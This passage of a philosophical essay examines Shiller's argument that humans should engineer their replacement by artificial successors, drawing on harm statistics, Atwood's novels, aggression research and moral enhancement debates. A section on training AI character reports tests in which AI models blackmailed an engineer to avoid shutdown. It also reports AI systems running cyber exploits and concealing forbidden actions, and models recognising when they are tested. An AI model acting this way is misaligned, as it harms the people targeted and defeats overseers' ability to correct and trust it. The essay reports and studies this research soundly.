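Shiller rules out forcing replacement on unwilling people, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Humans could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He doesn't want to stop anyone from having natural children, and he allows that a right to reproductive freedom may give people the final say. He takes no position on whether humans have an obligation to replace themselves, so they might do nothing wrong by carrying on. He concludes only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

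These limits make the conclusion much milder, but they make extinction much less likely. If just 1% of today's population kept having children, more than 80 million people would carry on the species. Shiller explains why people should want humanity to end, but not what should happen if some refuse.

In another footnote he finds it about as plausible that humans should go further and eradicate all animal life on Earth, giving those resources to artificial beings as well. This would end the suffering of wild animals. But animals cannot agree to their own replacement, so his promise not to override anyone's wishes would apply only to people.

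Even a gentle extinction might greatly harm existing people, which would make premise 5 false. Shiller replies that the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial offspring. But company may not be enough to prevent the harm. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks people to imagine that they will live a full life but that a catastrophe will destroy all human life 30 days after their death. He thinks many of their projects would lose value if they knew this. There would be little point, for example, in looking for a cure for cancer that nobody would be around to use.

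In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher accepts much of this but denies that the later generations have to be human. Artificial offspring who shared people's values and interests could carry on the same projects, perhaps more reliably, because they would be less fragile. Danaher presents this as a way to make present lives more meaningful, and does not argue for ending humanity. If he is right, though, suitable successors would prevent much of the loss that Scheffler describes.

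The offspring Danaher describes have to be like humans, but Shiller would welcome beings far more varied than humans are. The more successors differ from humans, the less they can help the last humans bear extinction. For example, a cure for cancer would be useless to successors that never fell ill.

### Three objections and his replies

One objection is that imperfection is good for people, because a life without obstacles would be happy but empty. Shiller accepts that good lives need obstacles, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have exactly the right ones. Nobody feels lucky to be prone to cancer, and parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. If some failings do improve a life, designers could include them, even a gambling problem. Given premises 1 and 2, this is a good reply, although designers would then have to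 decide which successors get which failings.

Another objection is that medicine and genetics could perfect humans instead. Shiller answers that evolution did not make human bodies easy to repair, that personality depends on very complex interactions between genes and environment, and that AI is advancing much faster than efforts to remove human failings. These are predictions, and newly designed successors could have faults of their own. His point about resources is stronger, because even perfected humans would need food and space. But it implies that even humans who had rid themselves of cruelty should be replaced by beings that needed fewer resources.

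The third objection is that humans are worth keeping for the sake of diversity, as gorillas and blue whales are. Shiller replies that designers could create beings far more varied than humans, that humans have destroyed a great deal of natural diversity, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for variety's sake. He suggests that artificial beings could use part of the Earth and let the rest return to nature. That suggestion conflicts with his footnote on eradicating animals, since a natural Earth would be full of the suffering he wants to end.

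He also allows that a token number of humans could remain in small communities. These communities would use so few resources that ending them would barely benefit the artificial population. By his own reasoning, then, premises 3 and 4 support a much smaller human population, but not extinction.

### Where a sceptic can get off

Shiller accepts that some people may read the paper as a *reductio*, an argument that leads to an unacceptable conclusion and so shows that at least one of its assumptions is false. He asks sceptics to say which assumption they reject, and suggests three possibilities.

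A sceptic could deny that anyone can create artificial minds, or that anyone could know they had succeeded. Shiller finds this reasonable, especially the doubt about knowledge, but warns that it does not answer the moral question. A better understanding of minds might remove the doubt, and the sceptic would then have no objection left to the argument.

He takes this doubt seriously in his later work. In *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* (2022), he warned that if the public mistakenly decided that early digital minds were conscious, humanity might commit itself to a future inhabited mostly by "zombies", which seem conscious but feel nothing. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), Shiller, Duffy and colleagues assessed AI systems under 13 views of consciousness. They found that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024,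 but not decisively. This doesn't settle what later machines could be like. Until we can tell whether a successor feels anything, we can't know whether replacing humanity would greatly increase the happiness in the world or eliminate it.

Sceptics could also hold that humanity's value is hard to replace. Shiller considers the idea that humans are valuable because they are natural, which no artificial being could be, but he thinks it ad hoc to treat naturalness as a chief virtue. Lavazza and Vilaça hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. This view doesn't block the argument either, because artificial beings would share those qualities if premise 1 is true.

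*Eigenism* (2026) offers a different defence, on which well-being has moral weight only if it is connected to the community that already exists. Billions of interchangeable AIs would then count for little, however happy they were. But it is hard to see why strangers' suffering should matter less because they have no connection to anyone else. G. A. Cohen held that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something more valuable could replace it. His view avoids this problem because it allows the successors' well-being to count.

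Finally, sceptics could hold that people owe future generations very little. The philosopher David Boonin, for example, responds to the non-identity problem by denying that the community in Parfit's story does anything wrong. Shiller considers this view extreme and says few people hold it.

He overlooks the more moderate option of accepting Future Nonmaleficence and rejecting Future Beneficence. This option doesn't require denying that machines could be conscious or claiming that humans have a special value.

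The argument depends on every premise, and each needs a different test:

| Step in the argument | Question that would test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Artificial minds can match human minds in every way that matters morally | Could an artificial being be conscious, and could anyone tell? |
| 2. Designers can leave out human vices and frailties, so artificial lives could be much better | How bad is humanity's record, could designers remove its causes, and by whose standard would the result be better? |
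| 3. The same resources would do more good if they went to artificial beings | How much well-being would each future contain, and does a larger total make a future better? |
| 4. People should greatly benefit future generations when the cost is low, even if this changes who exists | Is there a reason to create happier beings, or only a reason not to harm those who will exist? |
| 5. Humanity could end at a comparatively low cost to existing people | What would people lose if they knew that humanity was ending, and would they agree to it? |
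| 6. Therefore humans should engineer their own extinction | Could humans live alongside the new beings, and may they favour humanity even if the new beings are better? |

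## How bad humanity's record is

The more harm humans do, the more a harmless successor could improve on them. Shiller names aggression and cruelty among the faults that designers could leave out, but he doesn't try to measure the harm they cause. The philosopher David Benatar has based a separate argument on that harm.

### The misanthropic argument

Benatar is an antinatalist, someone who thinks it is wrong to have children. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes his Asymmetry Argument as philanthropic, because it concerns the harm that people suffer by coming into existence. In *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism* (2015), he argues instead from the harm that humans do to others:

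1. People have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of harm.
2. Humans cause vast amounts of pain, suffering and death to one another and to other animals, partly by destroying the environment.
3. So people have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.
4. Other considerations very rarely, if ever, defeat this duty.
5. So it is almost always wrong to create a new human.

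A presumptive duty holds unless something outweighs it. For example, a woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch has a duty to turn up unless her son has just broken his arm.

Step 1 applies the species' record to each new person, but a couple might object that their child will probably never kill anyone. Benatar could reply that most people take part in collective harm without killing anyone themselves, for instance by buying chicken.

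Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't favour replacement. An empty planet would satisfy its conclusion as well as a planet full of kind successors would, and step 1 would rule out creating successors that did vast harm. But an advocate of replacement can use step 2 without accepting the rest.

Kidd (2021), in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, defines misanthropy as a systematic moral condemnation of humankind "as it has come to be", which need not involve hatred. He builds on the work of David E. Cooper, whose *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018) condemns humanity largely for its treatment of animals. Both philosophers treat misanthropy as a judgment of humankind as a whole, so a misanthrope can still admire individual people. Jonathan Swift, for example, said he detested "that animal called man" but heartily loved John, Peter and Thomas.

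A misanthrope who condemns humanity as a whole has to show that its failings exist almost everywhere and are built into the way people live. Otherwise a critic can attribute them to a few cruel people or to unusual conditions such as civil war. Factory farming is a good example of such a failing, because it depends on millions of ordinary shoppers who would never hurt a dog.

Accepting this verdict doesn't settle how to respond to it. Kidd describes misanthropes who attack humankind, flee from it, try to change it or quietly accommodate themselves to it. He also thinks misanthropy doesn't require a theory of human nature, because the misanthrope's complaint is that people's ways of life have corrupted them, and things could have gone differently. If he is right, humans might lose some of their failings by changing their institutions, and successors that took over those institutions might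 acquire the same failings.

### What the figures measure

The largest numbers are for animals killed for food. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughtered 87,896,729,120 land animals in 2024, most of them chickens. That is about 11 for every person alive. The total is less exact than it looks because some countries send incomplete data. It also leaves out the male chicks that egg producers kill, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

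Official statistics record fish only by weight. Fishcount, a fish welfare project, converts the tonnage into numbers by dividing each species' total by the estimated average weight of one fish. It estimates that people caught between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year, on average, from 2000 to 2019, and used about half of them for fishmeal and oil. This estimate omits illegal catches and fish that crews throw back. Fishcount also estimates that farms killed 124 billion fish in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion.

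All these figures count deaths and leave out how the animals lived, so a hen kept in a cage all her life counts the same as one kept in a meadow.

Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's conflict database (*UCDP*, 2026). About 76,500 of them died in one-sided violence, such as massacres of civilians, and 14,500 in fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels. The database counts only direct deaths, so it leaves out a child who starves because an army has cut off the food supply. The death toll also doesn't reflect forced displacement, which the UN estimated was affecting 117 million people in June 2025.

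Counts of conflict deaths for the same year can differ in size and even in whether they show a rise or a fall. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, uses the Uppsala data and counts more than 255,000 deaths. The United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions* reports a 23% fall in documented civilian deaths in conflict in 2025, to 37,163, whereas Uppsala's figure for one-sided violence rose more than fivefold. The UN counts only the deaths it can document, and it could not determine whether another 13,165 victims were civilians.

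Homicide kills more people than war. The UN gives a global rate of 5.1 victims per 100,000 people in 2024, which implies about 415,000 deaths. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, counted more than 450,000 in 2021, over four times the number who died in conflicts that year. UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* (2026) explains that these are estimates based on national records. Countries with weak police and courts may miss many killings. The SDG Index, which tracks countries' progress towards UN goals, notes that the homicide rate excludes armed conflict but includes gang violence, so some cartel killings may be counted as both homicides and conflict deaths.

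Homicide figures also make it harder to blame violence on a few wars or exceptionally cruel people. CBS News reports that 83,000 women and girls were intentionally killed in 2024, 60% of them by partners or relatives.

The main source on vanishing species is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). The edition of 3 December 2026 covers 180,090 species and classes 50,633 of them, or 28%, as threatened, according to the Russian news report *Земля вымирает* ("The Earth is dying out") from 5-tv.ru. The IUCN has assessed fewer than a tenth of described species and did not choose them at random. "Threatened" means at high risk of extinction, so many of these species may survive.

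Far fewer species are known to have died out. By July 2019, the IUCN had recorded 873 extinctions since 1500, according to the World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019). The true number is probably much higher, because extinctions are often recorded long after they happen. *IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (Fräßdorf, 2026) reports that most of the species newly listed in July 2026 had disappeared decades earlier.

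Species loss is also a different kind of harm from the slaughter of animals. BGCI's *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026) reports that the list includes more than 50,000 tree species, and trees presumably cannot suffer. Someone who cares only about suffering will mind the loss of a tree species only if it affects animals or people, while someone who values species for their own sake will count it as a loss in itself.

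### Has violence declined?

Any replacement would happen in the future, so how humanity's record is changing may matter more than how bad it is now. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the centuries, relative to population. His evidence included the long fall in European homicide rates since the Middle Ages and the absence of war between great powers in the decades after the Second World War.

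Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb objected that the record of wars can't establish such a decline. A few enormous wars account for a large share of all war deaths, and they are so rare that several decades without one are little evidence about the underlying risk. For example, if wars on the scale of the world wars broke out at random, at a constant average rate of one per century, the chance of going 80 years without one would be *e*<sup>−0.8</sup>, or about 45%. The absence of such a war since 1945 would therefore be unsurprising even if the risk had never changed. The chance would fall to 5% only after about 300 years.

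This criticism shows only that the quiet decades are weak evidence of a fall in the risk of war, not that the risk has stayed the same. It also means one terrible year can't refute Pinker. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) mentions his claim alongside the rise in conflict deaths from 187,000 in 2024 to 244,600 in 2025. But violence in Sudan caused most of that rise, especially the massacres after the capture of one city, El Fasher.

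The evidence on homicide is better because homicides are mostly small, separate events, so no single one dominates the total. The global rate fell from 6.9 per 100,000 in 2000 to 5.8 in 2021, according to a UNODC study reported by Professional Security, although the study includes a caution about data quality. UN figures show a further fall by 2024.

Pinker is mainly concerned with the risk to each person, but total harm also depends on how many people there are, so it can grow while the risk falls. The slaughter of land animals has risen for 60 years. In 2024 it grew by 1.85%, about twice as fast as the human population. If this killing counts as violence, humanity has become more violent in total, even if people are now less likely to kill one another.

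### Weighing the harm against the good

Humans also make music, look after sick strangers and protect other species. Sei whales had fallen to about 15,000 adults by the mid-1970s and may have recovered to 45,000 after governments restricted whaling. The Arabian oryx died out in the wild in the 1970s, but people bred it in captivity and released it, and more than 1,200 adults now live in the wild. Humanity deserves only partial credit for these recoveries, because hunters had caused both declines.

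Whether good deeds make up for harm depends on whether we are judging the person who did them or the overall result. A surgeon who saves hundreds of patients and secretly poisons one is still a murderer, even though more people are alive because of him. Humanity could likewise deserve Cooper's condemnation even if the world is better with humans in it.

A rough sum shows how much the result depends on animals. Let one unit be the good in an ordinary year of human life, and suppose that each of 8.2 billion people enjoys that much every year. Suppose also that war and homicide together kill 660,000 people a year, and that each of them loses 40 years of life. Finally, let the suffering and death of each farmed land animal count for either 0.01 or 0.2 units of harm. In billions of units, the yearly totals are:

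| | Each animal counts for 0.01 | Each animal counts for 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good in human lives | +8.2 | +8.2 |
| Violent human deaths | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Land animals killed for food | −0.9 | −17.6 |
| Total | +7.3 | −9.4 |

The total turns negative once each animal counts for about 0.09 units, or one-eleventh of a good human year. If each of the roughly 1.8 trillion fish killed in a year also counted for 0.01 units, they would subtract another 18 billion units and make both totals negative.

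Violent human deaths barely affect either total, partly because the sum excludes all human suffering short of death, including torture, rape and poverty. Even so, any argument that adds up harms to show the world would be better without humans will probably have to rely on harm to animals.

The weights are invented, and people who agree on every fact about farming could still disagree about what the weights should be. Some farmed animals may also have lives worth living. If so, farming them does some good, which has to be weighed against the harm of killing them.

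If humans do more harm than good, the world would be better without them, even if nobody took their place. But the case for replacement doesn't depend on that. A successor only has to do better than humans, and it might do so even if humans do much more good than harm.

### Suffering without humans

The sum is also based on the assumption that the harm would stop if humans disappeared. The harm to farmed chickens would stop, because nobody would breed them. But many of the wild fish that humans catch would otherwise starve or be eaten by larger fish. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two of her offspring, on average, survive to replace their parents. If very young fish can suffer, the sea may contain a vast amount of suffering that humans don't cause.

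Farmland would also return to forest or grassland and fill with wild animals, many of which would die of hunger, disease or predation. Nobody knows whether they would suffer more in total than the farmed animals they replaced.

In some places, wild animals would be worse off without human protection. Australia has lost more than 40 mammal species since Europeans arrived, and Fräßdorf lists cats and foxes among the main causes. Settlers introduced both, so humans bear much of the blame, but the cats and foxes would keep hunting if humans were gone. The numbat, a small marsupial, had fallen to about 300 by the end of the 1970s. It has recovered to between 2,000 and 3,000, largely because people control its predators, and it could soon decline again if they stopped.

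None of this excuses human cruelty. Unlike a fox killing a numbat, a farmer keeping hens in cages can consider whether to do otherwise. But the numbat still suffers, so removing humans would not necessarily reduce suffering. Any gain for animals would depend largely on what the successors did, such as whether they farmed animals or helped wild ones.

### Which humanity to compare

The fair comparison is between a successor and the humanity that would otherwise exist. Similarly, an employer deciding whether to replace a clerk with an applicant should ask how each would probably do the job from now on, rather than compare the clerk's worst week with the best week the applicant promises.

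Advocates of replacement can easily make this mistake, because humanity has a long record of atrocities and the successor has no record. They may also compare a successor that has future technology with humanity as it is in 2026. A civilisation that could design minds without cruelty might also produce cheap meat without animals, or make its own members kinder. If humans stopped farming animals, the animal row would disappear from the table and both totals would return to about 8.2 billion.

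But humans may not improve. People have known for decades how hens live in cages, yet the number of animals humans slaughter has kept growing. At the 2024 growth rate, it would double in about 38 years. An advocate of replacement can reasonably refuse to assume that humans will reform themselves just because they could.

The baseline has to be a forecast of how humans would behave, and it should cover the period when the successor would be in charge. Someone who cites El Fasher as a reason for replacing humanity in 2200 needs evidence that humans would still be committing massacres then.

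## Whether cruelty could be designed out of a successor

Shiller assumes that designers of artificial beings could leave out human vices fairly easily. Nobody has designed a whole species, so the best-known attempt is fictional. In Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake* (2003), a geneticist known as Crake creates a gentle kind of human, the Crakers, to replace existing humans. He secretly vaccinates his friend Jimmy so that someone will be left to look after the Crakers, then spreads a virus that kills almost everyone else.

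### The Crakers

Crake blames the world's troubles on human nature. He looks for the trait behind each evil and tries to remove it:

| What Crake changes | What he hopes to prevent |
|---|---|
| Crakers do not notice skin colour | Racism |
| They lack whatever in the brain produces hierarchy | Rulers and domination |
| They live on leaves, grass and roots | Hunting, farming and wars over land |
| Women come into season about once in three years, turn partly blue and choose four partners | Jealousy, sexual frustration and rape |
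| They die suddenly at 30, before they can age | Fear of old age and death |
| He tries to remove the capacity for religion | Gods, kings and other symbols he considers harmful |

He struggles to remove religion. He thinks belief in God comes from a cluster of neurons, but taking out too much of that part of the brain produces a zombie or a psychopath. He also fails to get rid of singing and dreams.

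Before the first novel ends, the Crakers ask who made them. Jimmy doesn't want to tell them it was a mass murderer, so he makes up a creation story, and they come to revere Crake and their teacher, Oryx. When Jimmy goes away for a few days, they build a figure of him and chant to it to bring him home. In *MaddAddam* (2013), Toby, one of the survivors followed in *The Year of the Flood* (2009), tells the Crakers stories and teaches a boy, Blackbeard, to write. She worries that rules and dogmas will follow. Blackbeard eventually takes over writing the group's history.

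In Atwood's trilogy, the Crakers recover ritual and storytelling without becoming cruel. Atwood chose this outcome, so it isn't evidence of what real designers could do, but it is useful as a thought experiment about Crake's reasoning. He wanted to remove religion and art because he expected them to lead to kings and wars. Perhaps he didn't need to remove them, though the trilogy ends too early to rule out that the Crakers would later have kings.

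Most critics read *Oryx and Crake* as a dystopia. Roddis (2013) replies in *'Someone Else's Utopia'* that this depends on whose point of view the reader takes, because the Crakers thrive in a landscape where Jimmy can barely survive. Their surroundings also make the design hard to judge. The Crakers eat leaves and have hardly any neighbours, so they have little to fight over, and their gentleness may owe as much to plentiful food as to their genes. Crake would have had to observe them in a famine to find out.

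### Two kinds of aggression

Crake's method works only if a designer can remove a bad trait without losing good ones that depend on it. Aggression is the best-studied candidate for removal. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, the primatologist Wrangham (2017) divides it into reactive and proactive aggression. Reactive aggression is an impulsive response to a threat or frustration, as when a man punches a stranger for spilling beer on him. Proactive aggression is planned and aims at a reward, as when a man poisons his aunt to inherit her house.

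Humans are prone to proactive aggression, like chimpanzees and unlike bonobos. But they are much less prone to reactive aggression than chimpanzees are, which makes them more like bonobos in that respect. *Two types of aggression in human evolution* concludes that both sides in the long debate about whether aggression is part of human nature are partly right.

In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2019), Wrangham said that proactive and reactive aggression involve the same parts of the brain, but with different wiring between them. Selection can therefore change one without changing the other. Breeders can produce rats with a strong tendency to proactive aggression and a weak one to reactive aggression, and Wrangham thinks human evolution produced the same combination.

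A designer can't make a being peaceful just by making it calm. People who rarely lose their tempers can still organise a massacre, and calmness may even help them do it. According to *Honor in the Wild*, which draws on Wrangham's work, the evolution of self-control allowed humans to reduce their reactive aggression but increased their capacity for proactive aggression. Removing self-control would not solve this, because people also need it to keep promises, save money and stay patient with a crying baby.

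Wrangham's account of how humans became calmer is less certain. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), he infers from anatomical parallels with domesticated mammals that *Homo sapiens* has undergone unusually strong selection against reactive aggression for 300,000 years. He reviews nine explanations of this "self-domestication", including his own execution hypothesis, that humans became gentler because group members planned together to kill violent bullies, who then left fewer descendants.

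Nobody can measure how often such killings happened, as Wrangham admits in a passage quoted in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* says that scientists often dismissed self-domestication because its criteria were vague, it had no known mechanism and it seemed impossible to test, but argues that the theory has overcome many of these problems in the last 20 years. The two types of aggression could differ even if the execution hypothesis were false.

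*Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that researchers dispute whether a strict split between the two types makes sense, and that both can occur in the same person. For example, a man whose boss humiliates him on Monday might slash the boss's tyres on Friday. His anger is reactive, but he has had four days to plan. A designer who removed only impulsive anger might prevent a punch on Monday but not the revenge on Friday.

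### Breeding tame foxes

The most famous attempt to breed aggression out of an animal began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started selecting silver foxes for tameness. Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death. They started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. An experimenter regularly offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and recorded whether it bit, fled, put up with the contact or welcomed it. Only the tamest foxes bred, usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. The researchers did not train the foxes, because they wanted any change to come from the animals' genes.

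In a 1999 article for *American Scientist*, Trut reported that by the tenth generation, 18% of pups belonged to an "elite" class that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. The share rose to 35% by the twentieth generation and to 70–80% after 30 to 35 generations, by which time the project had bred about 45,000 foxes. Some foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails or patches of white fur. Many biologists took this as evidence for a "domestication syndrome", a set of physical changes that accompany selection for tameness.

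Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* in 2020. They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late 1800s, and found that some of the supposed side effects existed before Belyaev began. This doesn't cast doubt on the change in behaviour, but it weakens the idea of a domestication syndrome, and Wrangham's case for human self-domestication relies partly on physical similarities between humans and domesticated animals.

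The experiment shows that selection can greatly change an animal's temperament within a few decades. But Belyaev and Trut selected for friendliness towards people, which isn't the same as kindness. A fox that licks its keeper's hand might still kill every hen in a henhouse. If humans bred or built a successor by choosing the individuals that treated humans best, they might likewise get one that was still cruel to all other creatures.

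### Freedom to do wrong

Designers might instead try to improve moral character directly. Savulescu, who proposed the Principle of Procreative Beneficence, and the philosopher Ingmar Persson have argued that humans should look for ways to improve their own. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they say that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care mostly about their family, their friends and the near future, and they feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. These limits mattered less when the deadliest weapon was a spear. Today a few people with an engineered virus could kill millions, and billions of people can heat the planet together while few of them feel guilty.

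Persson and Savulescu conclude that education may not be enough, and that scientists should also look for drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They want to improve humanity rather than replace it. Crake wants to remove bad traits, whereas much of Persson and Savulescu's concern is that people's good traits are too weak.

The bioethicist John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He borrows a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing what one can't avoid, and that the freedom to do wrong is too valuable to give up. He also doubts that a treatment could remove bad motives and leave the good ones, because the same dispositions can lead to either. A strong aversion to a group may be racism if the group is an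 ethnic minority, but it is a healthy reaction if the group is a gang of torturers. He would rather rely on reasoning and education.

Savulescu and Persson argued in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012) that making people more moral need not make them less free. Some people are already much more altruistic and fair than others, and nobody thinks they are less free. They act well because they see good reasons to. If a treatment made other people more like them, those people would also be acting for reasons. A lifeguard who is never tempted to let a swimmer drown deserves as much thanks as one who has to resist the temptation.

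The God Machine is an imaginary supercomputer that monitors everyone's thoughts. It ignores small lies and minor cheating, but if someone is about to commit murder or another terrible wrong, it changes the intention, and the person believes they changed their own mind. Anyone who would never have tried to kill is unaffected and still does right for their own reasons. Savulescu and Persson accept that the would-be murderer may lose some freedom, but they argue that freedom is not the only value and that preventing murder can be worth the loss.

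Harris could reply that the machine takes away everyone's option of doing serious wrong, including people who would never have taken it. That is true, but without the machine, murder victims would lose every option. A harder problem for Savulescu and Persson is trust, since whoever controls a machine that can rewrite intentions could also use it to stop people from wanting to vote out the government.

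The God Machine overrides intentions that people already have. A successor designed without cruelty would avoid that part of the dispute, because it would never form cruel intentions. It would be much like a child born with a sweet temper, and few people think such a child lacks an important freedom.

Harris's doubt that good motives can be separated from bad ones is more serious for a designer. If the execution hypothesis is right, the capacity for planned violence once let people stop bullies from dominating them. A society whose members could not use force at all would be defenceless against anyone who could, whether that was a member with a mutation or manufacturing fault, or an outsider.

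### Training an AI's character

Shiller expects artificial beings to be easier to improve than humans because they would have no ancestors who fought over food and mates. But developers of the leading AI systems of 2026 first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it by humans, and then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. They have to correct bad behaviour that the model has already learned from this text, as well as avoid teaching it more.

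In a fictional test that Anthropic has studied in detail, its AI model Claude works for a company and learns from emails that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that models from many developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in such tests, and that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The models' written reasoning was often calm. Typically, a model reasoned that it could not pursue its goal after being shut down, so it should use the affair as leverage.

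Any being with a goal may find that hurting someone would help to achieve it. Harm of this kind is much closer to proactive aggression than to reactive aggression, and it needs no evolved taste for violence. Designing a successor without anger and spite would therefore not remove the temptation.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the behaviour largely to the first stage of training. They think that when later safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model treats it as the start of a dramatic story and follows a pattern of AI behaviour that it probably learned from science fiction. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

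They then compared ways of correcting it. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

| Extra training material | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
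| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Surprisingly, the model improved only a little when trained on examples of the AI behaving well in situations very like the tests. Explaining the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. The advice conversations worked best for their size, even though they were least like the tests, because the person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked it through. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

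In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training by trial and error.

This gives some support to Shiller's view. A fairly small amount of well-chosen text can change an AI's character a great deal, while a few million words probably wouldn't change a violent adult as much. A model that learns why an act is wrong may also apply the reason to cases that its developers never thought of.

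But good behaviour in one kind of situation may not carry over to others. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail afterwards. In unfamiliar situations, though, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training was broader. Opus 4.5 showed no misconduct in the tests of blackmail and similar behaviour, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

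Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is compatible with the success of Kutasov and colleagues' best methods, which may be exceptions. But the real incidents are a reason not to treat a perfect score on the blackmail test as proof of good character.

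AI may also help to solve the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the experiment covered faults that people already know how to measure, and Anthropic cautions that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

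Measurement would be a problem even with better training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers can't test a model in every situation it might meet, so they have to rely on samples. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, though not necessarily for the better. In one study, OpenAI found that models that thought a lot about what a test was for heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were informative.

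These experiments also measure something different from what a successor would need. Developers want an assistant that accepts human oversight, and the tests reward it for not resisting a legitimate shutdown by unethical means. Kutasov and colleagues got their best examples of ethical reasoning by instructing the AI to object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. A successor could not leave decisions to humans once they were gone, so it would need good judgement of its own. An AI that behaves well because it defers to people might behave quite differently without them.

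Some AI safety researchers already think well of some AI models' values. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts online as evhub (2025), compares Claude 3 Opus with the median human. Hubinger considers which he would rather have act on what it would want after learning more and thinking longer. He calls the decision close but would probably choose Claude. This is one researcher's opinion of a model his own company made, and he remains very worried about the alignment of future systems, which are the ones that could replace humanity.

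### A harmless being and a good one

If designers made beings that never wanted anyone to suffer and took no pleasure in suffering, those beings would not be cruel. They would not necessarily be good, though, since inanimate objects also lack cruelty. Being good also requires caring about others, understanding what would help or hurt them, and acting on that understanding even when it is inconvenient.

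Much of the harm that humans do involves little cruelty in this sense. Factory farming, for example, depends mostly on shoppers who only want a cheap dinner, and most of that demand would remain if human nature had no cruelty in it. A successor without cruelty could keep animals in cages to produce cheap food, or flood a valley full of animals to build a power station.

*MaddAddam* has two examples of harm without cruelty. The Crakers come across two violent criminals whom Toby has tied up. The rope is hurting the men, so the Crakers untie them, and the men escape and later kill people. In the same confusion, Craker men mistake two human women for willing partners because of how they smell, and force sex on them. Crake thought his design had put an end to rape. The Craker men bear the women no ill will, but they don't understand that a woman who smells ready might refuse.

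Some remedies for this would make the Crakers less innocent. To leave the prisoners tied up, they would have to understand that people can be dangerous and be willing to let someone suffer to protect others. The human survivors and a herd of intelligent pigs eventually hunt the two men down, which the Crakers could never have done themselves. A designer who wanted successors to be good as well as harmless would have to decide when they should use force and for whose sake, and humans have never agreed on that.

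## By whose standard a successor would count as better

Suppose engineers built successors that never fought or lied and almost always felt calm, but that also made no music, had no close friends and did not grieve when one of them died. A survivor of a civil war might consider them a great improvement on humanity, while a jazz singer might find them dreadful. The two could agree on every fact about the successors and still disagree about whether they were better, because they would be judging by different standards.

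Anyone who calls a successor better has to say by what standard. The standard could be valid regardless of what anyone thinks, or it could come from humans or from the successors themselves.

### A standard independent of everyone

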